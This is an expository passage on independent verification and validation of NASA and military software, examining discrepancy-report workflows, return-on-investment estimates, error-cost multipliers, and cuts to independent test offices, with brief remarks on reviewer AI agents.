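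### One discrepancy report, from detection to closure

An error that a reviewer finds has no effect on the software until a developer corrects it. Easterbrook and Callahan observed reviewers on the Space Station and on a NASA data system, and wrote typical scenarios to show how this happened and where it could fail. In one of them, a reviewer called Carl reports an error to a developer called Diane:

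1. Carl rewrites a section of the specification as a table and runs a consistency checker, which reports a conflict.
2. He traces the conflict to a mistake in the English text and files discrepancy report 101 in a shared database.
3. The report goes to Diane, who changes the text and marks the report as corrected.
4. Three months after Carl filed it, the developers release a new draft. The database shows that report 101 is waiting for his approval.
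5. Carl updates his table to match the new draft, runs the checker again, and finds no conflict.
6. He signs the report, which closes it. Nobody can close it without the signature of the person who filed it.

The procedure prevents people from forgetting an error, but it doesn't ensure that they understand or correct it. Carl may have created the conflict himself by making a mistake in his table. He may also be unable to find the sentence that caused it. He then has to attach his tables, an explanation of the checker, and evidence that the tables match the text, which makes the report hard to assess. Diane may not know the tool or understand the problem, and her correction may introduce another conflict. If Carl has no time to update the table, he may only read the new text and miss the new conflict.

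Even if a fix is correct, another developer can change a related paragraph after Carl signs the report and bring the same conflict back. Carl would find out only by updating his table and running the checker on every later draft. No software can warn him that the paragraph has changed, because only he knows how it connects to his table. An automated reviewer could repeat its checks after every change with little effort, if somebody keeps the closed findings and turns them into checks.

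Many of the other difficulties on Easterbrook's list concern timing. Developers keep working while reviewers analyze a draft, so the results may arrive too late or apply to text that no longer exists. New drafts of the bus requirements appeared about every two months. The researchers delayed their consistency analysis until a full version of the tool was available, and the developers rewrote the section before the analysis was finished. Starting earlier is also difficult because early drafts are full of gaps that the developers already know about and intend to fill.

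Reviewers also depend on the developers for information. Meetings with reviewers take up developers' time, and the developers may hesitate to release a draft if they expect the customer to see a long list of its faults. *Independent Validation of Specifications* (Easterbrook and Callahan, 1996) advises reviewers to match the report to the maturity of the document, and not to report gaps in an early draft that the developers can be expected to fill. Reviewers who report too many trivial problems overload the developers and the customer, and have less credibility when they find a serious one.

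### Phone calls instead of reports

Reviewers handled some errors without filing a report. In the 1996 scenarios, a reviewer called Alice reads a requirement that begins "Within 110ms of" and suspects that the figure is wrong. She makes a note of it and checks it about two weeks later. Her calculation confirms the error, so she leaves a voicemail for Bob, who wrote the section. Bob agrees and promises to correct it. Two months later, Alice sees the right figure in the new draft.

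People settled many minor problems this way. It took less work than a report, and a reviewer could raise a doubt without being sure. But Alice might lose her note or fail to find the author, Bob might never call back, and either of them might change jobs before the next draft. Bob might correct the figure in one paragraph and overlook it in another. Since there is no record, a colleague could later restore the old number without knowing that anyone had objected to it. The specification also doesn't link the figure to the data Alice used to check it, so a change in those data could make the new figure wrong as well.

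Easterbrook did not recommend tracking every error, because each report takes someone's time to assign, follow up and approve. Some large projects could keep several databases with different degrees of formality, but people would then have to coordinate them. The balance is probably different with AI agents, because an agent can record each finding in seconds. That removes most of the reason for an informal call, though someone still has to respond to each record.

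### When the developers disagree

Both scenarios assume that the developers accept the finding. Sometimes they deny that there is a problem, or agree that there is one but refuse to correct it because of the cost or the schedule. The most serious disputes are about whether it endangers anyone. If the reviewers decide that a disputed finding is not worth pursuing, they still track it in case it becomes more important. Otherwise they take it to higher levels of management:

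1. The reviewers and the developers try to agree between themselves.
2. The managers of the two contractors discuss it.
3. The reviewers ask the customer's IV&V manager to raise it at the next meeting of the change control board, which decides on changes to the system.
4. At the meeting, the reviewers explain the problem, its possible effects and what they recommend. The developers give their view and describe anything they have done to reduce the risk.
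5. If the reviewers are still dissatisfied, they can go to senior managers and finally to bodies such as the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises NASA from outside.

This process is not always hostile. Developers often leave a problem uncorrected because they lack staff or money, and reviewers may be better than the developers at persuading managers to provide them.

Easterbrook identified two weaknesses. First, each level can add a delay of several months, "whether intentional or not", while the developers continue to build on the disputed requirement, so the reviewers need an ally in the customer's organization who will press for a decision. Second, the reviewers have to explain a detailed technical risk, while the other side replies that removing it will cost money, which anyone can understand. Many of NASA's senior managers had little or no experience of software engineering,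 so the reviewers had to teach them some before explaining what might go wrong.

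## Shuttle launch-day software and the calculation of savings

Reviewers defending their budget usually argue that review saves more than it costs because errors are cheaper to correct early. Neal, McCaugherty and colleagues (1997) tried to confirm this in *A Case Study of IV&V Cost Effectiveness*, using records from the software that updated the Space Shuttle's data on launch day.

Intermetrics, which also reviewed the Space Station's software, reviewed the Shuttle's launch-day software from requirements to acceptance tests. Its analysts filed 109 issue reports. The researchers excluded seven that were unrelated to the development phases and two that raised invalid issues. The remaining 100 covered 695 errors in nine components. The researchers recorded the phase in which each error was found, but not the phase in which it was made.

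### Components with and without early documents

Reviewers could examine the requirements, preliminary design and detailed design for five components before coding began. The other four did not follow this usual sequence, and reviewers saw only some of the documents or none.

| Phase in which reviewers found the error | Five components with full documents | Four components with some or none |
|---|---|---|
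| Requirements | 50 | 57 |
| Preliminary design | 37 | 2 |
| Detailed design | 62 | 74 |
| Coding and unit testing | 21 | 374 |
| Integration and system testing | 0 | 18 |
| Total | 170 | 525 |
| Share found before coding | 88 percent | 25 percent |

Part of the gap was inevitable, because reviewers had nothing to read before coding in two of the four components and could only find those components' 77 errors later. Excluding these two raises the share in the right-hand column to 30 percent, still far below 88 percent. But that column mostly reflects a single component, which had 343 of the 525 errors.

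Some of the 374 errors found during coding may be requirement errors that had survived for months, but others may be mistakes a programmer made that week. The data don't include when each error arose, so nobody can tell which ones were discovered late.

Neal and colleagues concluded that review had reduced the project's total cost, although they had no cost data in dollars or hours. They also had no information on the severity of the errors, the size of the components, or what happened after the software went into operation. Every component had reviewers, so there was no control group. One author, Dan McCaugherty, worked for Intermetrics. The company's review manager assigned the issue reports to phases and had written many of them.

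The researchers took the small number of errors found in system testing as a sign that few remained. But they compared the reviewers' findings alone with a typical pattern for all errors in a project. A low count could also mean that the developers found the remaining errors, or that nobody did.

Like Goddard's results, the study supports the narrower conclusion that reviewers who receive the early documents find many errors in them before anyone writes code.

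### From error counts to a return

To turn such counts into money, analysts use the standard formula for return on investment:

Return = (N × (L − E) − R) / R

N is the number of errors that reviewers found early, L is the average cost of correcting one late, E is the average cost of correcting one early, and R is the cost of the review. A return of 0 means that the review saved as much as it cost, and a return of 2 means a net saving of two dollars for each dollar spent on review.

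Neal and colleagues had no data on correction costs, so they used published multipliers that give the cost of correcting an error in each phase relative to the requirements phase. One set came from Barry Boehm's 1981 textbook *Software Engineering Economics* and the other from a 1980 publication by Wolverton.

| Phase of correction | Boehm | Wolverton |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 1 | 1 |
| Preliminary design | 5 | 2.5 |
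| Detailed design | 10 | 2.5 |
| Coding and unit testing | 20 | 5 |
| Integration and system testing | 40 | 36 |
| Operation | 100 | No figure |

Elsewhere in their report, Neal and colleagues wrote, again citing Boehm, that the cost may grow by a factor of four to ten with each phase. That is much steeper than Boehm's figures in the table, which roughly double at each step after the first. At a factor of four, a requirement error that survived into operation would cost 1,024 times as much to correct, instead of 100 times.

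Applying the formula to the launch-day counts takes several assumptions:

- Correcting an error in the requirements phase takes one hour.
- The review took 4,000 hours, or about two people working for a year.
- Only the 282 errors that reviewers found before coding produce a saving.
- Without the reviewers, all 282 would have survived to the same later phase.
- All errors found in the same phase cost the same to correct.
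- Developers spend no time on false alarms or on meetings with reviewers.

The two figures in hours are invented because the study contains none. Correcting the 282 errors when the reviewers found them would have taken 1,662 hours with Boehm's multipliers and about 545 with Wolverton's. The saving is the additional time it would have taken to correct them all in the later phase.

| Phase the errors would have reached | Multipliers | Hours saved | Return |
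|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and unit testing | Wolverton | 866 | −0.78 |
| Coding and unit testing | Boehm | 3,978 | −0.01 |
| Integration and system testing | Wolverton | 9,608 | 1.40 |
| Integration and system testing | Boehm | 9,618 | 1.40 |
| Operation | Boehm | 26,538 | 5.63 |

The same 282 errors can therefore produce a loss of 78 percent or a gain of more than 500 percent. If the developers would have found the errors during coding, review either breaks even or loses most of its cost, depending on whether Boehm's or Wolverton's multipliers are used. The choice makes little difference if the errors would have lasted until system testing, because the two sets are close there. What the developers would have found by themselves matters as much as the multiplier, and Neal and colleagues had no data on it.

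The results also depend on the invented hours. If an early correction takes five hours instead of one, every saving is five times as large, and even the first row shows a small net gain.

A more cautious calculation uses the four poorly documented components as a comparison. It assumes that, without full documents, reviewers would have found the other group's 170 errors in the same proportions by phase as in those four. On that assumption, full documents saved about 1,640 hours by Boehm's multipliers and 490 by Wolverton's. If all 170 errors would instead have reached operation, Boehm's multipliers give 15,725 hours, almost ten times as much. The cautious figures estimate what reviewers gain from seeing documents early, which the data can address, rather than whether to hire reviewers at all.

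### NASA's claim of 83 to 1

NASA's IV&V facility reported that its work had saved the agency $1.6 billion in the 2006 fiscal year, close to a tenth of NASA's whole budget. The facility had spent $19 million on review and multiplied this by a return of 83. It arrived at 83 in four steps:

1. It counted 794 serious issues that reviewers had found in requirements: 490 in Shuttle software, over an unstated period after 1993, and 304 in science missions between 2004 and 2006.
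2. It multiplied them by 200, on the assumption that a requirement error costs 200 times as much to correct in operation. The result is 158,800.
3. It did the same for issues found in later phases, with smaller multipliers, and reached a total of 186,505.
4. It divided this total by the number of issues from all phases, 2,239.

The result is an average multiplier that estimates how much more an issue would cost to correct in operation than in the phase where reviewers found it. Laurent Bossavit, who wrote a book about poorly supported beliefs in software engineering, objected that a return on investment has to compare money saved with money invested, and that NASA had divided issues by issues. The facility knew what it spent on finding problems but gave no figure for what developers spent on correcting them.

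The savings calculation works only if finding an issue costs about as much as correcting it early. Dividing $19 million by 2,239 issues gives about $8,500 to find each one, although the $19 million covers one year and the issues span several. If an early correction also costs $8,500, the return is about 80. If it costs $500, correcting an issue early saves $41,000 at an average multiplier of 83, and the return falls to 3.8.

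Bossavit also questioned the assumption that every issue would have survived into operation. He calculated that the ratio would have been less than 3 to 1 if the developers had found each issue one phase later. His point was that the answer depends heavily on a guess, and he didn't claim that this scenario was more realistic.

In NASA's defense, the facility counted only issues that would have impaired a mission objective and had no workaround, and such errors are more likely than most to be expensive. The Shuttle data raise a different problem because NASA released 22 versions of the flight software between the 1970s and 1999. Zelkowitz and Rus (2004) found that some traditional measures of detecting and repairing defects do not apply to software with so many releases. An error may be new in one version and years old in the next, so it has no obvious place in a single sequence from requirements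 to operation.

The calculation also omits the main reason for reviewing such software, which is to prevent the loss of missions and lives. The facility's acting director told SpaceNews that in six years its engineers had caught 248 flaws that could have caused the loss of a mission, and possibly of lives. If even one of them would have destroyed a spacecraft, catching it could be worth more than all the savings in programmers' time. But the facility itself judged what the flaws could have caused, and nobody knows how many the developers would have caught before launch.

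### Other estimates and the usual cost of review

Other analysts calculated much lower returns. Hunt (2012), in *An approach to Return on Investment (ROI) for Independent Verification and Validation*, cites studies that put the return at 2 to 10 times the investment, and a 2008 NASA study that found values from 1.5 to 12. The NASA team could not identify a common method of calculation, and even case studies that used the same method gave different values.

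Dabney, Barber and Ohi proposed their own method in *Estimating direct return on investment of independent verification and validation* (2004), and in 2006 published another version that uses COCOMO II, a standard model for estimating the cost of software projects. Hunt found this work interesting but hard to apply to future projects, and managers have to decide whether to pay for review before a project starts.

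The estimates are also less independent of one another than they may appear. McCaugherty of Intermetrics wrote the launch-day study and co-wrote the main source for the range of 2 to 10. Dabney helped produce a set of NASA cost multipliers, and COCOMO II is largely Boehm's work.

Published figures for the cost of review vary less than those for the return. Neal and colleagues cite studies in which review added 10 to 15 percent to the cost of development. Hunt puts independent review and quality assurance together at 5 to 10 percent of a project's total cost. These figures leave out the time developers spend answering reviewers, which is one reason Goddard's costs rose much more, by about 85 percent.

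Hunt thought a complete review should cost at least as much as the developer's own testing, which he put at 30 percent of development costs. He wrote that companies selling review closely guard their methods of estimating its cost, and "then they guess".

His break-even calculation shows that the savings from review depend heavily on the quality of the original software. He assumed that review costs 30 percent of development, that correcting a defect early costs as much as writing one line of code, that correcting it in operation costs 100 times as much, and that without review every defect would reach operation. Reviewing 1,000 lines then costs as much as writing 300, and each defect that review catches early saves as much as writing 100, so review breaks even at three defects per 1,000 lines.

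Hunt expected unreviewed software to contain seven to ten defects, so review saves money in his example. Goddard's software averaged 0.5 to 0.6 errors per thousand lines in operation, and review would not save money at that rate, even with a multiplier of 100. With a multiplier of 10, the break-even point rises to 30 defects.

### Whether late correction is as costly as claimed

Boehm's curve combined data from large projects at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs in the 1970s. According to *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023), he found a flatter curve for small projects, and in 2001 he and Victor Basili estimated that correcting an error after delivery costs about 100 times as much as correcting it early in large systems, and 5 times as much in small, non-critical ones.

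NASA's own multipliers go higher. Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues (2004), in *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle*, estimated that a requirement error costs 21 to 78 times as much to correct in integration and testing as in the requirements phase, and from 29 to more than 1,500 times as much in operation. Their estimates are for large systems that include hardware, such as spacecraft and military aircraft, where a late change may mean rebuilding a part. The highest estimate for operation is more than 50 times the lowest, so an analyst could justify almost any return by choosing a figure from that range.

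Much of the evidence behind these figures is hard to check. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced nearly all the citations they found back to Boehm's book or related work. The original studies did not include their data points, and in two of them it was unclear whether "cost" meant effort or money. Stecklein and colleagues had listed nine earlier sets of figures as studies of error costs. Menzies and colleagues found that only Boehm's used real project data. Four were fictitious examples, and the others included an exercise on paper and a source that gave no evidence.

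Bossavit went further, judging that the evidence for Boehm's curve falls short of any reasonable standard of research and finding that one of the cited studies showed a ratio of 2 to 1 in the opposite direction (TechWell, 2013). He also searched for the origin of a popular chart credited to the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute". According to the newsletter Computer Things (2021), he found no such study, and the institute seems to have been an internal training program, if it existed.

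Menzies and colleagues then tested the belief on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, in which developers logged their working time in minutes. The table shows how long it took to deal with requirement errors. Each figure is the time a team spent on a review or test, divided by the number of defects the team removed during it.

| Phase in which the team removed the error | Median, in minutes | 90th percentile, in minutes |
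|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | 13 | 42 |
| Code inspection | 13 | 45 |
| Unit testing | 10 | 40 |
| Integration testing | 33 | 95 |
| System testing | 24 | 126 |

The researchers found no statistically significant increase for requirement errors. But the times within each phase varied so much that their test could easily have missed a real increase, and the medians for integration and system testing are about two to two and a half times the first figure. The data are strong evidence against a 40-fold rise before delivery in these projects, but weak evidence against a doubling.

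If requirement errors take 1.85 times as much effort to correct in system testing as they do earlier, as these medians imply, finding the 282 launch-day errors early saves about 240 hours instead of 9,600. The return on the assumed 4,000 hours of review falls from 1.40 to −0.94.

The projects were different from the Shuttle, however. Half of them lasted 61 days or less, and the median size was about 4,200 lines. All used the Team Software Process, in which developers check their own work and then inspect one another's, so the teams removed 44 percent of defects before coding. Two of the four authors worked for the institute that developed the method. Most important, the data stop at delivery, so they can't be used to test multipliers of 100 or 200 for errors in operation.

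Other records also suggest a modest rise. In *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake*, Jones analyzed about 7,000 defects from one safety-critical project and found that the time to fix them grew roughly with the square root of the number of phases they had survived. A defect found four phases later took about twice as long to fix as one found a single phase later. According to a survey that Menzies and colleagues cite, some kinds of non-critical defect at NASA's Johnson Space Center averaged 1.2 hours to correct early in a project and 1.5 hours late. In the same survey, engineers from Toshiba and IBM reported much higher ratios of 137 and 117 between correction after delivery and early correction on large projects, but they supplied no data.

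These results may be compatible if most errors are cheap to fix at any time and a few are very expensive. Computer Things tentatively concludes that late errors do cost more, and cites a study in which the slowest fixes took six days or more. Those fixes were for problems such as interactions between features or unacceptable overall performance, which are easier to catch in requirements than in code. A median barely reflects such errors, though catching them early may account for most of what review saves.

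For ordinary software before delivery, the logged data support a multiplier of about 2 much better than one of 40. After delivery, there is little recorded data besides Goddard's averages, which rose by a factor of 7 to 10 between coding and operation.

Jones includes the cost of looking for errors, which most arguments for early review leave out. People who will not read a requirements document may be willing to try a running program, so some errors are cheaper to find late even if they cost more to correct.

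### Review and correction costs with AI agents

Reviewing an AI agent's work can add a large percentage to its cost but only a small dollar amount. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) tested an external checker that reports rule violations to a coding agent, which then tries to repair them. The checker raised the cost per change from $0.06 to $0.17 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from $0.91 to $1.73 for Claude Fable 5.1. These increases, about 180 and 90 percent, far exceed the usual 5 to 15 percent for human reviewers. But the larger dollar increase, 82 cents, would pay for less than a minute of a person's work at $60 an hour. If a person has to read each finding, their time will make up most of R in the formula.

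It is less clear whether late correction also costs more with agents. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026) describes a large change to a program of 717,000 lines, in which a person and an agent revised the specification fourteen times before generating any code. It reports that fixing a defect in the specification takes a paragraph, while fixing the same defect in generated code takes a set of linked changes. This is plausible, but it comes from one project that did not measure the two costs separately. Model use over three days cost $2,430 in total.

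*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) tests the value of a good specification in a more controlled way. Cutting the specification to a bare user story, a short statement of what a user wants, raised the agent's costs by about 30 percent on average. The increase ranged from 13 to 115 percent over five tasks, with no clear change in how often the agent succeeded. Removing only the section on edge cases made no measurable difference to cost. The experiment measured the effect of missing information. Wrong information may affect costs differently, because an agent given a precise but mistaken criterion has no reason to spend more.

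In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), allowing agents to make corrections raised the average number of tokens used per run by 47.2 percent and led to more successful final deliveries. Tokens are the units of text for which model providers charge. This increase is closer to the modest rises in logged human data than to Boehm's curve, though it does not compare early and late correction of the same error.

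Neither figure includes the effects of an error outside the code. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development* suggests, as a judgment, that late correction is most expensive when a requirement error has become part of a system's architecture, contracts or stored data. An agent could correct the pharmacy's notice period for a few cents, before or after release, but by the time anyone noticed the mistake, customers would already have run out of medicine. A calculation based only on rework would assign almost no value to catching that error early.

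## What Air Force, Army and Navy programs found

Measuring what reviewers save requires a comparison with the same software built without them, which neither the Goddard projects nor the Shuttle's launch-day records could provide. In the fall of 1995, researchers at Virginia Tech came closer. They had two groups build software from the same requirements and gave only one group independent reviewers, who used a review method from the US Army.

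By then the armed services had used independent review for about thirty years. Wallace and Fujii (1989), in *Software Verification and Validation*, trace the practice to the loss of a Mariner spacecraft in the early 1960s. A misused hyphen had caused the guidance software of its Atlas rocket to steer by the wrong radar data. The Air Force then required, for every mission-critical launch, independent review of both the code and the guidance equations, which were in effect the specification. A later Air Force pamphlet covered any system whose failure could kill someone or do more than $550,000 of damage to equipment.

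### The Virginia Tech experiment

NASA's Langley Research Center paid for a test of the Software Engineering Evaluation System (SEES), a set of review procedures that the Army's Software Engineering Directorate had developed. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of independent verification and validation* (1999), Arthur, Gröner and colleagues gave two groups the same requirements, and each group designed, coded and tested its own software. One group worked with a team of independent reviewers, while the other checked its own work. The researchers recorded the faults found in each phase and the time needed to remove them, then tested how well the finished software worked.

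The table combines the results from *Adding Value to the Software Development Process* and Arthur and Nance's *Verification and Validation Without Independence* (2000).

| Measure | Group with independent reviewers, compared with the other group |
|---|---|
| Time of discovery | Faults found a full phase earlier |
| Effort to remove faults | About half |
| Finished software | More correct in operation and substantially more robust |
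| Documentation | Substantially better |
| Variation in the development process | Lower, by a statistically significant margin |

The first result is more direct than Goddard's because the Virginia Tech data covered every phase, while Goddard's laboratory counted errors only from the start of coding. The Virginia Tech researchers could therefore see faults carry over from one phase to the next. The reviewers found ambiguous statements in the requirements and design documents before the statements could lead to further faults.

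The experiment was less suited to showing whether reviewers notice a requirement that is clear but wrong. Both groups started from requirements that already described a solution. If the researchers also judged the finished software by those requirements, a mistake in them would have misled both groups and made the final test wrong too.

Halving the effort for faults found one phase earlier fits Goddard's data, in which the effort per error roughly doubled with each phase. But the figure is an average per fault, so it can fall while total effort rises. For example, if one group spends two hours on each of 40 faults and a reviewed group spends one hour on each of 100, the reviewed group spends 100 hours instead of 80, plus the reviewers' own time.

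Arthur and Nance attribute the better documentation to constant oversight and to reviewers who insisted that developers resolve the reported problems. This part of the benefit came from following up findings, as with the signed discrepancy reports on the Space Station. A reviewer agent that only lists faults in a set of criteria would not provide this benefit.

The design's main weakness is that it had only one group in each condition. Identical requirements removed the differences between projects that complicated the Goddard comparison, but one group could still have done better on every measure in the table because it had better programmers. A statistical test on the faults can show that the two groups performed differently, but not that the reviewers were the reason. The reviewed group also had extra people working on its product, and nobody tested whether the same number of extra developers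 would have helped as much.

Arthur and Groener (1997) state in *An Assessment of SEES Based on Operational Experiences* that the 1995 study tested a modified form of the Army's method. In a later critique, *Verification and validation of operational software*, Arthur and Gröner (2004) found that some of the activities the method prescribed, and the absence of others, had hurt the review.

Reviewers also have to deal with developers' reactions to them. *Anticipating and Mitigating the Professional Challenge to Independent Verification and Validation* (1998), which draws on its authors' work as reviewers, describes four phases in these reactions: denial, anger, cooperation and dependence. It treats three of them as harmful, presumably all except cooperation. Goddard's developers showed some dependence when they relied on the reviewers to find errors.

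The experiment is useful for AI agents mainly because the second group checked its own work, much as a working agent does when it rereads its own criteria. The result favors having someone else do the checking. The experiment had only one group on each side, so it is a reason to run the same comparison with agents rather than a measurement to rely on.

### Four Air Force projects

The Air Force data cover larger programs but have no comparison group. In 1981, J. W. Radatz analyzed the reviews of four projects for the Rome Air Development Center, an Air Force research organization, and Wallace and Fujii summarize his analysis. The projects included real-time command and control, missile tracking and avionics software, and a program that computed trajectories under time pressure. They ranged from 90,000 to 176,000 lines of code and took two and a half to four years. Each had 5 to 12 reviewers,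 compared with an average of 1.1 on Goddard's review team.

The reviewers reported 1,259 discrepancies, more than 300 per program. They found between 50 and 89 percent of the errors before development testing began, and more than 85 percent of the errors affected reliability and maintainability. Wallace and Fujii do not say what share were requirement errors, so the data can't show how much of the benefit came from reviewing requirements.

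They also give an average of 5.5 errors per thousand lines for the Air Force programs, compared with 2.3 at Goddard. The Air Force average doesn't match the total of 1,259 discrepancies. The largest program had 176,000 lines and the other three had at least 90,000 each, so the total comes to fewer than three discrepancies per thousand lines. Some reports may have covered several errors, as they did for the Shuttle's launch-day software, where 100 reports covered 695 errors.

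The savings depended heavily on when the review started. The last column applies the return-on-investment formula to the savings Wallace and Fujii report.

| Start of review | Projects | Savings, as a share of the cost of review | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements phase | 2 | 92 to 180 percent | −0.08 to 0.80 |
| Coding phase | 2 | 20 to 28 percent | −0.80 to −0.72 |

Wallace and Fujii first write that one review in the second pair began during coding and the other during testing, but later write that both began during coding. The later version is more likely to be correct, because a review that began during testing could hardly have found half of its errors before testing.

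On these figures, a review that began with the requirements saved roughly what it cost or somewhat more, and one that began with the code recovered about a quarter of its cost. The best result, savings of 1.8 times the cost, is below the range of 2 to 10 that Hunt cites and far below NASA's figure of 83. The pattern agrees with the launch-day data, in which reviewers who received early documents found far more errors before coding. But each row covers only two projects, and the programs differed in other ways besides when the review started.

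The method counts the time a programmer would have spent finding each error as a saving, then subtracts the time spent evaluating the reviewers' report. The subtraction is an improvement on most estimates, which leave that time out. The net saving was 1.3 to 6.1 hours of programmer time per error.

These hours probably can't account for the larger savings. At 5.5 errors per thousand lines, the largest program would have had about 970 errors, and at 6.1 hours each, the review would have saved about 5,900 hours. Even the smallest team (five reviewers) on the shortest project (two and a half years) would have used about 25,000 hours. The saving would then be less than a quarter of the review's cost, not 92 percent or more. The rest most likely came from an assumption about how much more the errors would have cost to correct later. If so, the figures share the weakness of the other estimates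 based on multipliers.

Arthur and Nance describe Radatz's analysis as a comparison of projects with and without independent review, but according to Wallace and Fujii, all four projects had reviewers. Arthur and Nance conclude that software costs about as much to develop with independent review as without it, but two favorable projects are too few to support that conclusion.

Wallace and Fujii were more careful. They noted that the largest Goddard project was just over half the size of the smallest Air Force one, and asked whether the error rates of large and small projects are comparable. They also wondered whether the developers or reviewers in one study had been more experienced. They tentatively concluded that the benefits depend on the project.

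They also listed the costs, and estimated that review adds 10 to 30 percent to a project. Developers lose time explaining the system and answering invalid reports, and they have to write more documents. On military projects, somebody also has to arrange access to classified data. Florence (2012) wrote in *Independent Verification and Validation*, a conference tutorial based on work for military and civilian agencies, that review of complex and critical systems can cost as much as development.

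### Distance and delay

In the Navy's Trident submarine program, one naval laboratory developed the software and a second reviewed it. The 1993 committee of the National Academies judged that this arrangement successfully separated the reviewers from the developers in management, money and technical work. Both laboratories belonged to the Navy, which shows that a customer can achieve this separation without hiring an outside company. The committee gave no figures for the errors the second laboratory found or what it cost, so Trident is an example of how to organize a review but doesn't show that this arrangement finds more errors.

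The Navy and the Air Force sometimes also had a review contractor report to a group entirely outside the program. NASA's review contractors for the Shuttle instead reported at the same level as the developers.

The Air Force told the committee that its reviewers had found errors that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. It also believed that the mere presence of capable reviewers made developers work more carefully. If so, counts of discrepancies understate the value of review, because careful developers leave fewer errors to find. But the Air Force gave these views in a presentation, and the committee's chapter includes no data to support them.

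The same presentation reported that feedback slows as reviewers are less involved in the developers' daily work. In the case of the pharmacy's reminder software, a reviewer who attends the developers' meetings hears them agree on seven days' notice and can object that afternoon. But she has heard their reasons, uses their checklists and has to work with them the next day, so she may accept the number. A reviewer in another organization receives the draft weeks later and works out the notice period from the delivery schedule. He is more likely to catch the mistake, but the developers may have written the code and its tests by the time his report arrives.

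How much this delay matters depends on how quickly errors become harder to correct. If a late correction takes about twice as much work, as the better data for ordinary software suggest, a few weeks' delay is worth accepting for a reviewer who notices errors the team has missed. If it takes 40 times as much, a less independent reviewer who answers the same day may save more work. A slow finding can also be useless if the developers have already rewritten the text, as happened on the Space Station.

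The committee noted that even fully independent reviewers usually work closely with the developers, so that findings reach them quickly. It thought this interaction was the most valuable part of review and did not consider the number of discrepancies the only measure of success. Wallace and Fujii recommended choosing reviewers who already know the type of software, concentrating on its critical parts, and checking each report before sending it so that developers don't waste time on false or trivial ones.

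With AI agents, separating the reviewer from the working agent need not cause the same delay. A reviewer agent can read a draft immediately and return its findings in minutes, even if it shares no instructions or conversation with the working agent. But the working agent can also write the code in that time, so it has to wait for the review if the findings are to arrive before coding starts. The slowest step will then probably be a person deciding which findings are right.

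Florence objected to people saying they were "doing IV&V on a document", because IV&V continues throughout development. By that standard, a reviewer agent that reads the acceptance criteria once and never sees the design, code or test results is doing an independent document review rather than IV&V. That may still be useful, but the Air Force's results came from reviewers who stayed with a project for much longer.

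### How the Pentagon reduced its independent test office

The 1993 committee thought managers should expand a review when software changes are large, deadlines are critical and an undiscovered error would be expensive. It observed that deadlines and tight budgets can lead managers to reduce the review instead. They can have reviewers examine only a few functions in depth, or just monitor the process and run some limited tests. The committee warned that the most limited kind of review gives little assurance about how software will behave in unusual conditions.

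*Independent Verification and Validation* (Arthur and Nance, 1996) cites a technical manager with 25 years' experience of major military software, who said that projects should include independent review but in most cases do not. This is one person's impression. Florence described a program office that had reviewers but did not understand why their work took so long and cost so much. The office asked him to find ways to reduce the time and cost.

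The best-documented recent cut was to the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees tests of whether weapons work in use and how they withstand live fire. Operational tests examine a system that already exists, while requirement reviewers examine what developers intend to build, often years earlier. The cut therefore provides no evidence about how many requirement errors reviewers catch, but it does show how an independent body can lose much of its capacity while continuing to exist.

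Congress created the office in 1983 because it was concerned that the military services were not testing weapons adequately and that it was not getting the information it needed to oversee them, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2025). On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to eliminate every function that was redundant or not required by law. DefenseScoop reported that the office had 82 civilian and 12 military staff before the order, which reduced the civilians to 30 and allowed 15 military staff. This cut civilian staff by 63 percent and total staff by about half. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the office also had to end contractor support within seven days unless it requested a review of particular contractors. A letter from Warren's office (2026) cites a USNI News report of an 80 percent budget cut.

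Hegseth argued that the eliminated work slowed weapons delivery, and he expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. Former defense officials said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* that the change could speed up delivery but might remove critical independent oversight. The Air Force described a similar trade-off, although here the Pentagon cut the number of reviewers instead of moving them closer to the developers.

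MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office* reported that Hegseth also put Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, in charge of the office. Quade had relevant experience but came from one of the services whose testing the office is supposed to oversee.

A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress, reported in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the changes had reduced the testing office's capacity to oversee the testing of 173 weapon systems. The testing office lost many of the staff who assessed individual programs. If the number of systems stayed the same, the order increased the load from about two systems per civilian employee to almost six. GAO's finding concerns capacity, not the number of faults missed.

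The law protected the office's existence and core duties, but not its size. The official who reduced its staff also heads the department that buys the weapons, so the office lacked full financial independence even though Congress had required it. A company could weaken a reviewer agent in the same way by limiting how many criteria it may read or how long it may run, and the project's records would still list an independent review for every change.

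## How NASA's independent review lost and regained money, authority and coverage

NASA's software reviewers have also faced cuts, and the best-documented dispute concerned the Space Shuttle. In the early 1990s, Shuttle managers twice planned to end independent review of its flight software, arguing with some evidence that their own checks were good enough.

### Review after the Challenger accident

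After the loss of the Shuttle Challenger and its crew in January 1986, NASA asked outside experts to examine its safety procedures. A National Research Council panel reported in January 1988 that NASA ran its software checks well but that their independence was doubtful. One IBM group wrote the primary flight software, another reviewed it, and the managers of both groups reported to the same person. The panel wanted organizations outside both the Shuttle program and the centers that developed its software to be responsible for approving the review. Two months later, the House science committee also urged NASA to set up independent review.

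Although NASA thought its procedures were adequate, in May 1988 it expanded an existing contract with Intermetrics to include independent review, at about $4 million a year. It also formed a 16-member steering group of officials and contractors, which met once. The members agreed that the Shuttle program should improve its checks, but their chairman then moved to the space station program and they never submitted recommendations. When the Shuttle's avionics office sent them a draft policy that November, only six replied. All six wanted a separate review office, but the Shuttle program did not create one.

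GAO (1991), then called the General Accounting Office, concluded that NASA had made "virtually no progress". By then Intermetrics had made 219 recommendations.

| NASA's response | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Implemented | 6 |
| Awaiting analysis or a decision | 51 |
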